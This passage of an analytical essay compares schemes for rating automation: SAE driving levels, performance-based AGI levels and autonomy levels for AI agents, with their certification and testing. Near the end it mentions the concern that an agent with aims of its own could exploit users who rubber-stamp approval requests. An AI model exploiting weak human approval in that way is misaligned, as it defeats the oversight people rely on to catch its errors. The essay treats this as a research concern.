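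Tesla can improve a supervised system with more data, a bigger model or a faster chip, but the system will stay at Level 2 as long as its design requires a supervising driver. To reach Level 3, Tesla would have to build the system to do all of the driving within some domain and to alert the driver in time to take over. It would also have to tell drivers that they could stop watching, which a better model might justify.

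### Handing the driving back

Critics of Level 3 worry most about the moment when the car signals the user to take over. A user who has been watching a film for half an hour, for example, has seconds to look up, work out what is happening and drive. Level 3 lets users disengage, which Endsley and Kaber wanted to avoid, but still relies on them in an emergency.

Speed makes this harder. Suppose a user needs ten seconds to take over properly. In that time the car covers:

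| Speed | Distance in ten seconds |
|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m |
| 95 km/h | 264 m |
| 130 km/h | 361 m |

The system has to detect a problem at least that far ahead, or handle it without help until the user is ready. A late request also has worse consequences at high speed, because braking distance grows roughly with the square of the speed. A car needs about 4.7 times as far to brake from 130 km/h as from 60 km/h.

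Under SAE International's definitions, a Level 3 system should prompt the user to take over early enough for a typical person to respond, and it keeps driving in the meantime. Carmakers can also monitor the user to guard against misuse, which SAE considers useful mainly at Levels 2 and 3. If the user still doesn't respond, the vehicle may have a "failure mitigation strategy" that brings it to a controlled stop, perhaps in its own lane with the hazard lights on.

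These answers help, but the main worry remains. A car stopped in a motorway lane endangers its occupants and everyone behind it. The phrase "a typical person" also rests on an assumption about people, which refining the definition cannot make true. Only experiments can show how quickly real users respond after half an hour of reading. The level specifies only that somebody is supposed to respond, so it doesn't change if that person is asleep.

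### "Level 2+" and "Level 2++"

Carmakers and analysts now describe some systems as "Level 2+" or "Level 2++". S&P Global uses "Level 2+" for advanced systems that can drive hands-free while the driver supervises, and notes that people sometimes call these "Level 2++". J3016 includes neither label. SAE rejects fractional and qualified levels, such as 2.5 or "partial Level 4", because they make it unclear who is responsible for what.

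Defenders of the labels usually argue that Level 2 has become too broad. It includes both a car that keeps its lane and distance on a motorway and one that turns left at a busy junction. Buyers care about that difference, and giving both cars the same number doesn't help them choose.

The criticism is fair, but a plus sign is a bad remedy. It suggests that a "2++" car is almost at Level 3 and that its driver can watch the road a little less, when the driver's job is the same as at plain Level 2. That job may even be harder, since there is more to watch for in a city and a system that rarely errs gives the driver little reason to stay alert. An SAE usage specification such as "Level 2, hands-free, on city streets and motorways" is better because it gives a buyer the extra information without suggesting that supervision is optional. Carmakers would still have to publish separately how often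 the driver has to step in.

### Telling Level 3 from Level 4

The boundary between Level 3 and Level 4 is easy to define but hard to observe. A Level 4 feature never depends on a user to perform the fallback, though it may still alert the user to take over. In SAE's example, a Level 4 motorway feature alerts the person in the driver's seat to take over as the exit approaches, just as a Level 3 feature would. If the person ignores the alert, the feature brings the car to a minimal risk condition.

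A Level 3 car might also stop itself when its user fails to respond. The standard classes this stop as a failure mitigation strategy, which is a function of the vehicle and not of the driving system, whereas a Level 4 stop is part of what the feature is designed to do. A driver behind might see the same thing in both cases, since a minimal risk condition can sometimes be a stop in the lane.

SAE knew that readers found this confusing. SAE International's *Amending the Automated-driving ‘Constitution’* presents clearer language on Levels 3 and 4 as the main change of 2021. The revised text defines "failure mitigation strategy" separately and addresses remote support, which had complicated the boundary further. The 2018 edition had already put a feature at Level 3 if it sometimes relies on a remote person to perform the fallback, even in a taxi with nobody in it. Under the 2021 text, a company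 that runs driverless vehicles may still provide remote assistance as part of its normal fleet operations. Level 4 therefore allows a remote worker to advise a stuck car, but excludes features that need the worker to take over when the car can't make itself safe.

SAE's own publicity caused some of the confusion. An interviewer for *Autonomous Vehicle Engineering* (2021), SAE's magazine, suggested that much of the public controversy stemmed from SAE's one-page chart of the levels. SAE's representative replied that nobody wanted to confuse people and invited the technical press to propose changes. SAE has since revised the summary descriptions. In SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), Level 3 requires human driving after an alert or an evident malfunction, while at Level 4 human driving is "not needed to mitigate risk". The new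 wording rightly distinguishes the two levels by whether safety depends on a human taking over, although SAE adds that these short descriptions are not the definitions.

### Choosing a level by declaring it

If the level follows the developer's intent, a developer can apparently choose its level by announcing it, which would be a serious weakness in a scheme that regulators and courts rely on. Under the United Nations vehicle rules, Regulation 157 covers Level 3 lane-keeping systems and Regulation 171 covers advanced Level 2 systems. S&P Global reports that carmakers can introduce approved Level 2 features widely because regulators face fewer legal hurdles. Companies therefore have an incentive to describe their systems as Level 2, since this gives them easier access to the roads and leaves liability with the driver.

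Overstating a level is the easier abuse to catch, because there is evidence of how the system was designed. A manual that tells the user to be ready to take over contradicts a claim of Level 4, and so does employing staff to remotely drive cars that can't stop safely on their own. An isolated failure is weak evidence, since the standard allows for defects, but a failure that the company expects and has hired people to handle is part of the design.

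J3016 protects much less against understatement. A company could build software that hardly ever needs help, require the driver to watch anyway, and stay at Level 2 indefinitely. The label would accurately describe the driver's role, but it would mislead a regulator who took Level 2 to mean that the car can't do much by itself.

SAE's main reply is that J3016 is meant to classify features, not impose requirements. SAE describes it as a technical document rather than a legal one. A feature isn't "unsafe" or "non-compliant" just because it doesn't meet the definition of Level 4. The 2026 edition repeats that J3016 is not a safety standard. SAE also tries to keep J3016 general and leaves more specific definitions to its other committees.

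This is a good answer to anyone who treats the level as a safety rating. It works less well where a law attaches duties to the level, because the developer's description of its own product then helps decide which duties apply. Legislators can reduce this problem by attaching duties to things an inspector can check, such as which roads the system operates on, whether it monitors the driver, and how often people have to intervene.

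### The revised standard and Level 3 approvals in 2026

SAE and ISO issued technically equivalent documents in 2021, but their texts may now differ. In SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), Barbara Wendling, who chaired SAE's committee, hoped the joint effort would get the whole industry to use the same terms, and conceded that the older text had contained a fair amount of North American jargon. SAE's new edition is dated 20 September 2026 and has 52 pages, up from 41 in 2021. It still ties roles to the design of the system and keeps the example of the inattentive driver. DIN's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* lists an ISO project, begun in August 2023, to replace the 2021 document. ISO's catalogue still showed the old edition in July 2026, so a contract that cites "the SAE/ISO levels" should specify the edition.

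Regulators have continued to accommodate Level 3. S&P Global reports that Regulation 157 now allows speeds of up to 130 km/h and automated lane changes. Each country must first adopt the change into its own law, and by April 2026 only a few had done so, including Germany, Croatia and the Czech Republic. ISO has also published a standard for Level 3 motorway systems, *Intelligent transport systems* (2026).

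China is writing separate rules for Level 2 and for the levels above it. In August 2026 its industry ministry announced a mandatory national standard on the safety of autonomous driving systems, according to China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026). 24 Chasa's *Китай събира обществено мнение за нов национален стандарт за системи за подпомагане* reports that a draft standard for Level 2 would require drivers to stay actively engaged and carmakers to prevent misuse, and that the ministry plans to bring it into force on 1 January 2027.

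## Defining levels by performance against people

The SAE levels classify a driving feature by the job its developer designed it to do, however well it does that job. The performance levels of Morris and colleagues instead depend on how well a system does in tests compared with people, whatever its developer intended. Most readers know roughly what it means to beat nine out of ten skilled adults, so the levels are easy to explain. They are harder to apply, because an evaluator also has to know which people to test, which tasks to use and how many of those tasks the system must do well.

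### Six principles and six levels

Morris and colleagues reviewed nine existing ideas of AGI, from the Turing test to OpenAI's charter, and drew six principles from them:

- Judge what a system can do, not how it does it. It needn't think like a person or be conscious.
- Judge both generality and performance.
- Require cognitive tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, but not physical ones.
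- Count what the system could do, even if nobody has deployed it.
- Test it on things people value in real life, even if they are hard to score automatically.
- Define stages on the way to AGI, not a single finish line.

The scheme has separate columns for narrow systems, which do one clearly defined task or set of tasks, and general systems, which handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

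| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online jobs |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
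| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None yet |

Level 4 was originally "Virtuoso". The examples are approximate, since no standard set of tests exists for placing systems.

The first principle is also a reason to leave size out of the criteria. Stockfish, a chess program that runs on an ordinary laptop, is at Level 5 in the narrow column, while the ChatGPT of 2023, which ran in data centres, is at Level 1 in the general column.

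The lowest boundary fits the first principle less well because it depends on how a system works, while the others depend on performance. A calculator beats everyone at arithmetic, so its performance would put it at Level 5, but it is at Level 0 because it isn't AI. This inconsistency hardly matters for calculators, though it is relevant to anyone copying the scheme.

### The placement of chatbots in 2023

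In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged the leading chatbots Competent at some tasks, such as writing short essays and simple code, but Emerging at most others, including mathematics and tasks that depended on getting facts right. They therefore rated the chatbots Level 1, or "Emerging AGI", overall.

The same models also appear in the narrow column at Level 2, "Competent", for the few tasks they did well. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) describes the scheme as placing current systems at Competent narrow AI and at no level of AGI, but the scheme also rates them "Emerging AGI", which is one of its levels of AGI.

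The September 2025 text still lists "Competent AGI" as not yet achieved, but its assessment of chatbots is still dated September 2023, so it is poor evidence about later models. Several of the scheme's creators, including Meredith Ringel Morris and Shane Legg, co-wrote *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* with Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), but that paper plots only three hypothetical systems. Any claim that a 2026 model is "Competent AGI" therefore has to be based on test results.

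The levels can clear up some arguments about whether AGI has arrived. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig claimed in 2023 that chatbots already were AGI. Morris and colleagues match that use of the term to Level 1, most other definitions to Level 2, and the definition in OpenAI's charter to Level 4. People who use different definitions could therefore agree about every test result and still disagree about whether a system is AGI.

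### Which people

The reference population is the group of people evaluators compare a system with. At Level 1 the comparison is with an unskilled person, at Levels 2 to 4 with adults who have the relevant skill, and at Level 5 with everybody.

The choice of comparison group can change a program's level. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 adults play chess, and that a program beats 60 of the players and all 900 non-players. It is at the 60th percentile of players, which makes it Competent. Among all 1,000 adults, it beats 960 and is at the 96th percentile, which would make it Expert.

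Someone also has to decide who counts as having the skill. If only the 50 adults in a chess club count, and the program beats 15 of them, it is at the 30th percentile and falls short of Level 2.

Morris and colleagues don't keep to their own reference population. They rate DALL-E 2 Expert because it produces better images than most people can draw. Under their rule, it would have to match the 90th percentile of adults who can draw to be rated Expert, which is a much higher standard because most people draw badly.

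Burnell and colleagues chose a demographically representative sample of adults who finished upper secondary school or the equivalent, a population that is easier to recruit. Percentiles from this sample aren't interchangeable with the earlier ones. A system at the 90th percentile of this sample on questions about contract law might still be worse than nearly every lawyer. The newer sample makes more sense for the basic abilities they want to test, such as attention, for which it would be odd to recruit only "skilled" adults.

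Distinguishing the top levels requires a large sample of people. With 100 people, the difference between the 99th percentile and beating everyone depends on one person, who may have performed worse than usual. Burnell and colleagues point out that the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify, and that no practical sample is likely to include the full range of human ability. Level 5 is workable for chess, where the best players are known, but not for writing a letter of condolence, because nobody knows who does it best or how to score the letters.

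Evaluators must also decide what help the people in the comparison may have. Morris and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car should be compared with drivers who have modern safety aids, since those are the drivers it would replace. A system that matches the median unaided person might perform well below the median person with good software.

### Which tasks, and how many of them

Morris and colleagues think nobody could write down everything a general system can do, so instead of providing a list of tasks, they propose a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding new ones. They also don't fix the share of tasks a system must pass. In one place they say a level requires a given performance on "most" tasks, which could mean 51 per cent. In another they expect the share to be very high, though probably not 100 per cent, because people are generally intelligent without being good at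 everything.

Suppose an evaluator tests a system on ten tasks, and its percentiles among skilled adults are 97, 95, 92, 91, 90, 88, 74, 63, 55 and 30. If a certain number of tasks must reach the bar, the level depends on the result at that place in the list:

| Tasks that must reach the bar | Deciding percentile | Level |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 90 | Expert |
| 6 of 10 | 88 | Competent |
| 9 of 10 | 55 | Competent |
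| 10 of 10 | 30 | Emerging |

The last row assumes that someone at the 30th percentile of skilled adults does at least as well as an unskilled person. The system's results are the same in every row, so unless the scheme fixed the share beforehand, a developer could call the system Expert, a critic could call it only Emerging, and both would be correct.

Even with a fixed share, a system's level can change if the list of tasks changes. Suppose a system must reach the 50th percentile on nine in ten tasks to be rated Competent, and it does so on exactly nine of ten. The evaluator then splits the weakest task into three tests, and the system scores at the 30th percentile on each. It now reaches the 50th percentile on nine of twelve tasks, or 75 per cent, and drops from Competent to Emerging. A developer could raise its system's level by merging the tasks the system does badly and splitting the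 ones it does well.

Some tasks may also be compulsory. If learning new skills is one of them, and it is the system's weakest result, the system is Emerging whatever share of tasks the scheme requires. Morris and colleagues raise the possibility of compulsory tasks without settling it, though they call the ability to learn new skills essential to generality. They also recommend that developers publish the levels a model reaches on different tasks, which would let readers apply a stricter or looser rule themselves.

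### Lists of abilities from psychology

Later schemes borrow from psychology to decide which abilities to test. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as AI that handles as wide a range of mental tasks as a well-educated adult, and does them at least as well. They take their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists developed over a century by studying which test results rise and fall together.

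The list has ten abilities worth 10 points each, divided among smaller skills. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, gives 4 points for finding hidden rules, 2 for deduction, 2 for working out what other people know or believe, and 1 each for planning and adapting to feedback. Hendrycks and colleagues scored two OpenAI models:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
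| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5's total of 57 means that it earned 57 of the 100 points that a highly proficient, well-educated adult would earn, not that it beats 57 per cent of adults. The paper specifies tasks and gives examples but has no fixed set of questions. Evaluators may use the best tests available and grade the answers themselves. This makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the test, but two careful evaluators could reach different totals.

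*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses competing definitions of AGI, rates this one highly on breadth. An existing theory fixes the ten abilities in advance, so nobody can drop the ones that a system does badly. That prevents much of the splitting and merging in the example above. The paper also finds the definition ambiguous about whether it is enough for a system to succeed when someone prompts it.

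The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) designed its AI Capability Indicators, published in June 2025, for officials to use without interpreting test scores. The indicators describe five levels for each of nine abilities: language, creativity, problem solving, social interaction, knowledge (with learning and memory), critical thinking (with metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking), vision, handling objects and robotic intelligence. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, such as retrieving web pages, and Level 5 covers every aspect of the human ability, according to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*. Experts relied on test results where they existed and on their own judgement where they didn't. More than 50 specialists wrote or reviewed the work, and they rated AI as of November 2024 between Level 2 and Level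 3 across the scales.

The OECD criticises the "100% of humans" standard of Morris and colleagues as abstract and hard to measure. It acknowledges that its own comparison with people is uneven, because some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts. Its scales also have the share problem, because a system must reliably have "most aspects" of a level to be placed there. The experts put language models at the threshold between Level 2 and Level 3 for language, because the models had many aspects of Level 3.

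The ratings also describe the best that AI as a whole can do, not what any particular system can do. The OECD suggests Level 5 on all nine scales as a possible benchmark for AGI. Under that benchmark, a robot that handled objects perfectly and a separate chatbot that wrote perfectly could both count as progress toward AGI, even if nobody could combine them. To prevent this, the benchmark would need to require a single system to reach Level 5 on all nine scales. That system would also need a body, which neither Morris and colleagues nor Hendrycks and colleagues require for AGI.

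Separate ratings are still useful for questions that a single level can't answer. OECD (2026) compares AI's ratings with the demands of different occupations, and finds the smallest gap in routine information processing and administrative work. But AI advances faster than expert panels can rate it. The OECD's *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities*, from early 2026, still described the indicators as a beta version and made updating them a priority for the year.

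Burnell and colleagues kept the percentiles of the earlier DeepMind scheme and added the list of faculties it lacked. The list has eight basic faculties (perception, generation of outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning) and two that combine them, problem solving and social cognition. Evaluators would give a system unpublished tasks for each faculty, have a large sample of people do the same tasks under the same conditions, and plot where the system's performance falls among theirs.

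Many of the tests don't exist yet. The largest gaps are in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced a public contest to build the missing ones. Evaluators can't use the framework to place a real system until they have these tests and human results on them.

### When an average hides a failure

A system could score 90 out of 100 on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues and be unable to store any new memories. They acknowledge this, compare the condition to amnesia, and recommend publishing all ten scores with the total. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to weighting the ten scores equally because a system that scores 90 per cent on speed gains 9 points towards general intelligence even if it remembers nothing between sessions.

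Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tries to solve the problem with a different kind of average. For scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, the generalised mean is:

M(*p*) = ((*s*₁ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

When *p* is 1, M(*p*) is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, the weakest scores count for more. At 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of the *n* scores. Fourati's measure is the average of M(*p*) as *p* runs from −1 to 1.

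| Model | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Fourati's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 16% | 24% |

(Fourati's ordinary average for GPT-5 is one point higher than the total in the current text of Hendrycks and colleagues.)

Improving the weakest ability raises the stricter averages sharply. If GPT-5's score for memory storage rose from 0 to 3 points out of 10, its ordinary total would increase only from 57 to 60, but its geometric mean would rise to about 54 per cent.

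The 16 per cent figure depends heavily on how Fourati handles zeros. A geometric mean is zero if any score is zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. GPT-5 has one zero among its ten scores, and making the replacement a thousand times smaller would roughly halve the figure. Fourati also argues that 24 per cent is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, where one version scored about 18 per cent. This is weak support, because the share of puzzles solved and the share of human proficiency are different measures.

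Strict averages can also give the wrong result for people. A deaf adult might score zero for auditory processing and so have a geometric mean of zero, but that wouldn't mean they lacked general intelligence. Only some failures are disabling for nearly everything a system does, and no formula can identify those from the scores alone. A scheme's author could instead name the abilities that matter most, set a minimum for each, and give reasons.

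Burnell and colleagues avoid an overall score. A system matches at least half of their human sample across the board only if it is above the median on all ten faculties, the rule used in the last row of the invented example. One weak faculty is therefore enough to keep a system from meeting this standard. Burnell and colleagues expect such a weakness to make a system fail at some real tasks that most people can do, but say researchers still need to demonstrate the connection. Scores may still be averaged within each faculty. Memory, for example, covers both general facts and particular events, so a system that knew a lot of history but forgot yesterday's meeting could get a respectable score.

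### Whether human abilities fit machines

Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory groups abilities that correlate in people but may not correlate in machines. Burnell and colleagues think it likely that some aspects of human cognition won't matter for AI, and that AI will develop abilities their list doesn't cover. Language models already take in text directly, without seeing or hearing it, which no person can do.

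Krakauer examined the published scores of 39 language models on 14 benchmarks. If the model that does best at mathematics also does best at coding and general knowledge, a single underlying factor can explain most of the differences between models. For eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, one factor explained 92 per cent of the variation on four benchmarks. For four models released from September 2024 onwards, when reasoning models arrived, it explained 64 per cent. The usual figure for people is 40 to 60 per cent. The newer models seemed to split between those better at working through problems and those better at recalling facts.

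Krakauer acknowledges that four models are far too few to establish a split. The early figure may also be high because developers made each new model better at everything. But if the split is real, a single level for a whole system loses more information about newer models than it did in 2023.

A more practical disagreement concerns systems that do a human task differently from the way a person would. Many AI systems appear to remember a long project because their software feeds the earlier documents back to the model each time. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "contortion" that uses a strength in working memory to mask the lack of long-term storage. But Morris and colleagues' first principle is to judge what a system can do, not how it does it. By that principle, a system that correctly answers a question about last month's meeting has done the task, whether it remembered the meeting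 or reread the notes.

Testing could settle part of this disagreement. Hendrycks and colleagues also claim that the workaround takes a lot of computation and breaks down on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. If they are right, a system that relies on it would get a low percentile against people on a month-long task, and no one would have to decide what counts as memory. If the system did as well as the people, using the workaround would not lower its rating in a scheme that ranks performance.

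## Assigning an autonomy level to an AI agent

An AI agent's autonomy level depends on how much of the work the agent leaves to its user, much as the driving levels depend on what a car leaves to its driver. It differs from a performance level, which depends on how well a system does its work. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role. The user is whoever makes the first request, and may be another AI agent. For example, if a chatbot passes a medical question to a specialist agent, the chatbot is the specialist's user.

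### One request at five levels

Feng and colleagues follow the same agent and the same request through all five levels. The agent shares a computer with its user and can browse the web, operate other programs, run code and write documents. The user asks how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

- At Level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the project and does most of it. The agent suggests search queries when the user opens a search engine, summarises reports on request, and offers to complete lines of code when the user starts charting a dataset. It acts only when the user asks or approves.
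- At Level 2 the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, and the user edits it and divides up the tasks, perhaps giving the agent the reading and keeping the data analysis. They work in parallel and put their findings in a shared document. If the agent starts citing papers that don't exist, the user can take over.
- At Level 3 the user is a consultant. The agent plans and does most of the work, but asks which parts of the literature to explore further and whether its references look reliable. The user comments on the draft and can pause the agent.
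- At Level 4 the user is an approver. The agent displays its plan without asking for comments. It contacts the user only when it is stuck or needs approval, for example to get a password for a database or to confirm the format of the report.
- At Level 5 the user is an observer. The agent produces the whole report, including the data analysis and charts. The user can read a log of its activity and press an emergency off switch, but can't intervene in any other way.

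Feng and colleagues placed Microsoft Copilot at Level 1, OpenAI's Operator at Level 2, Google's Gemini Deep Research at Level 3 and the coding agent Devin at Level 4, based on public releases and demonstrations up to June 2025. Operator is at Level 2 even though "operator" is also the name of the user's role at Level 1.

A higher level isn't necessarily better for the user. Level 1 suits expert work in which a mistake would have serious consequences, and Level 2 suits people who want to learn by doing part of the task. Level 4 saves time when a task involves many low-stakes decisions. Feng and colleagues think the risks of Level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases, because small errors can build up with nobody to correct them. They make an exception for agents in closed test environments, and for work so complex that a person's involvement would make the result worse.

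### Taking over and giving feedback

Suppose the draft report gives the wrong year for a fall in employment. At Level 2 the user can correct the year in the document, or take over the whole chapter and finish it. At Level 3 the user leaves a comment and the agent makes the correction, though it may misunderstand the comment at first. The user can make the agent pause, redo a step and carry on, but can't do the step for it.

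This boundary is easier to observe than many others because an inspector can check for an edit function and a takeover button. The user has to be able to edit while the agent is working, since anyone can edit a finished report in a word processor.

However, Level 2 and Level 3 differ both in who does most of the planning and work and in whether the user can take over. These don't always change together. An agent might write a whole report by itself in a document that the user can edit at any time. The division of work would then match Level 3, but the user's controls would match Level 2. Feng and colleagues write that at Level 3 there "may be no mechanism" for taking direct control, which doesn't settle how to classify such cases. Anyone who uses these levels in a contract should specify whether the division of work or the user's controls determine the level.

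The boundary between Level 3 and Level 4 depends on what the agent asks. A Level 3 agent might ask the user what the report most needs to include. A Level 4 agent has already chosen a format, such as a casual document with bullet points, and asks the user to confirm it. If the user says no, the agent offers other formats.

### Whether capability "unlocks" autonomy

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, so a very capable agent may have to consult its user before every action, while a much weaker one may work alone on simple, well-defined tasks.

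Morris and colleagues connect capability and autonomy more closely. They pair each of their autonomy levels with the performance levels at which they think people could successfully adopt that way of working:

| Autonomy level | Who does what | Possible with | Likely with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | The person does everything | | |
| 1. AI as a tool | The person is in full control and hands over routine subtasks | Emerging narrow AI | Competent narrow AI |
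| 2. AI as a consultant | The AI does a substantial part when asked | Competent narrow AI | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI |
| 3. AI as a collaborator | Person and AI are equal partners | Emerging AGI | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI |
| 4. AI as an expert | The AI leads, and the person guides it or does subtasks | Exceptional narrow AI | Expert AGI |
| 5. AI as an agent | The AI is fully autonomous | | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence |

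General systems tend to make an autonomy level possible at a lower performance level than narrow systems do, because they may be much better at the task being handed over than their overall level implies.

The two views are mostly compatible. Morris and colleagues don't expect people always to choose the highest level available. They note that even if fully self-driving cars were common, learners and examiners would still have reasons to use cars with no automation. Feng and colleagues accept that capability can influence autonomy. Together, the papers suggest that capability limits which levels work well and that developers choose among those levels.

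The two schemes disagree more about the highest level, because they define full autonomy differently. Morris and colleagues list autonomous personal assistants as "not yet unlocked", while Feng and colleagues already place two research systems, Voyager and The AI Scientist, at Level 5. Morris and colleagues assume that a fully autonomous AI acts as people want without constant oversight and knows when to consult them. Feng and colleagues place an agent at Level 5 if its developer lets the user only watch it or switch it off, even if the agent works badly. An assistant that handled its owner's affairs but asked about difficult decisions could be at Level 5 for Morris and colleagues and no higher than Level 4 for Feng and colleagues.

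### Testing an agent with help at hand

A buyer may want to check a developer's claim about an agent's level. Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation", in which a person or another AI agent stands by to help while the agent attempts a set of tasks. The evaluator sets a pass mark and proceeds as follows:

1. Run the agent with no help. If it reaches the pass mark, it is at Level 5.
2. If it falls short, run it again with a helper who can approve or refuse its actions. If it now passes, it is at Level 4.
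3. If it still falls short, let the helper also give advice and feedback, as a Level 3 user would. Keep adding help, down to Level 1, until the agent passes.
4. Use the helper's record of what they did to confirm the level.

Placing an agent at Level 1 could take five rounds. To save money, an evaluator can start at the level they expect and add or remove help from there.

Suppose an agent gets these results:

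| Help available | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 55% |
| Approvals | 72% |
| Approvals and consultation | 84% |

The agent is at Level 3 if the pass mark is 80 per cent, Level 4 if it is 70 per cent, and Level 5 if it is 50 per cent. The level means little without the pass mark and the tasks, and a buyer would learn more from the three percentages.

This procedure mostly measures capability. Suppose the developer installs a better model, and the agent now completes 81 per cent of the tasks with no help. If the pass mark is 80 per cent, the agent moves from Level 3 to Level 5, even though the user has the same controls and the agent follows the same rules about when to consult the user. The developer hasn't changed the agent's autonomy as Feng and colleagues define it.

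Design does matter if the agent has to wait for permission. An agent that needs approval for every step will complete nothing in the first round, however good its model is. Once the helper starts approving its actions, it may pass easily and be placed at Level 4. The test therefore mostly measures design in agents that wait for approval and capability in agents that don't. It also can't assign a level to some agents. If an agent built for Level 5 completes 55 per cent of the tasks and the pass mark is 80, the evaluator can't add approvals, because the agent has no way to receive them.

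It would be clearer for an evaluator to identify the level from the agent's controls and its rules for involving the user, then report separately how often the agent succeeds when people use it at that level.

### Certificates and agents one approval away from Level 5

Feng and colleagues want evaluations like this to support "autonomy certificates". A government body, nonprofit or company would certify the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", an argument, backed by evidence, that the agent behaves at the claimed level and no higher. The certifier would then run its own private tests. The developer would have to renew the certificate after adding a tool or moving the agent to a different environment, though minor changes might get a quicker review.

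Certificates could also help developers who combine agents from different companies. Agents in a group will all wait for instructions if every one is at Level 1, and they may hardly communicate if every one is at Level 5, which makes the group hard to steer or debug.

A Level 3 certificate is supposed to assure people that an agent won't act with less user involvement than Level 3 requires. The assisted evaluation shows only that the agent needs advice to succeed often enough, and the agent may not wait for that advice. In the first round of the example, the agent attempted the tasks with nobody there and failed at 45 per cent of them. A certifier would have to withhold advice and approval and see whether the agent stops.

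A lower level doesn't always mean a lower risk. Feng and colleagues note that some companies' safety frameworks treat an AI's ability to complete certain tasks on its own, such as earning money, as a sign of danger. A Level 5 agent that earns money by itself would meet this criterion. A Level 4 agent that needs only one simple approval from its user to do the same would not, even though it carries similar risks.

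How much an approval requirement reduces risk depends on who gives the approval. A fraudster will approve every step of a fraud, so the requirement hardly reduces the risk of misuse. A careful accountant might refuse a mistaken payment, so it could prevent an accident. But even careful people may stop reading requests if they get fifty a day. Feng and colleagues consider such rubber-stamping an unsolved problem, and worry that an agent with aims of its own could exploit it. An evaluator could measure how much protection the approvals give by inserting some bad requests and counting how many the users refuse.

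### Inspecting the code

An evaluator can avoid some of these difficulties by reading an agent's code without running it. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, did this for ten applications that use AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents. Inspection is cheaper than a live test, and the agent can't do any damage during it. Three researchers graded each application on five attributes:

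| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy | Applications graded "higher" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Specific tools | Can run any code | 8 |
| Environment | Limited internet access, memory and computing power | Isolated from the machine it runs on | Access to both the internet and the machine | 7 |
| Orchestration | Fixed sequence of steps | Flexible, with a limit | No limit | 3 |
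| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Consults the user about when to stop | Never consults the user | 7 |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs | 0 |

In AutoGen, one setting determines whether an agent asks for human input after every step or not at all. A developer can change this setting without changing the model, which supports the claim that autonomy is partly a design choice. Developers often kept AutoGen's default settings, so the people who write a framework also influence how much autonomy many agents have.

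The first two attributes concern what an agent could affect. Feng and colleagues would call this agency and keep it separate from autonomy, because an agent with powerful tools may still ask permission before using them. Reading the five grades separately is therefore better than adding them up.

The raters agreed fairly well overall, scoring 0.64 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement on actions was only 0.30, partly because developers can add their own tools, which don't appear in AutoGen's settings.

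The human-in-the-loop grades are also hard to interpret. In two of the applications, Dream Team and GraphRAG, one sub-agent involves a person, as a fallback or as the main source of input, while the others run alone. The raters agreed to place Dream Team among the applications that never consult the user and GraphRAG among those that always do. Cihon and colleagues add that if one agent asks for approval after every mouse click and another only after trying several search tools, it is unclear how to compare them without knowing what each does between requests.

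Another approach is to grade an agent by how much the model decides what the program does. Cihon and colleagues include an example from LangChain, which makes software for building agents. At the lower grades, the model produces text at points that a programmer has fixed. At the next grade, it chooses one action from a list written by people. At the grade after that, it chooses both the steps and the actions, still from a list. At the highest grade, the available actions have no fixed limit. *Fully autonomous AI agents should not be developed* (Mitchell et al., 2025) argues against building agents with full autonomy.

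A programmer can apply this kind of scale without deciding what counts as collaboration or consultation. But the scale leaves out the user's role. A model may choose every step of a program and still need a person's approval before taking each one.

### Measuring how people use AI

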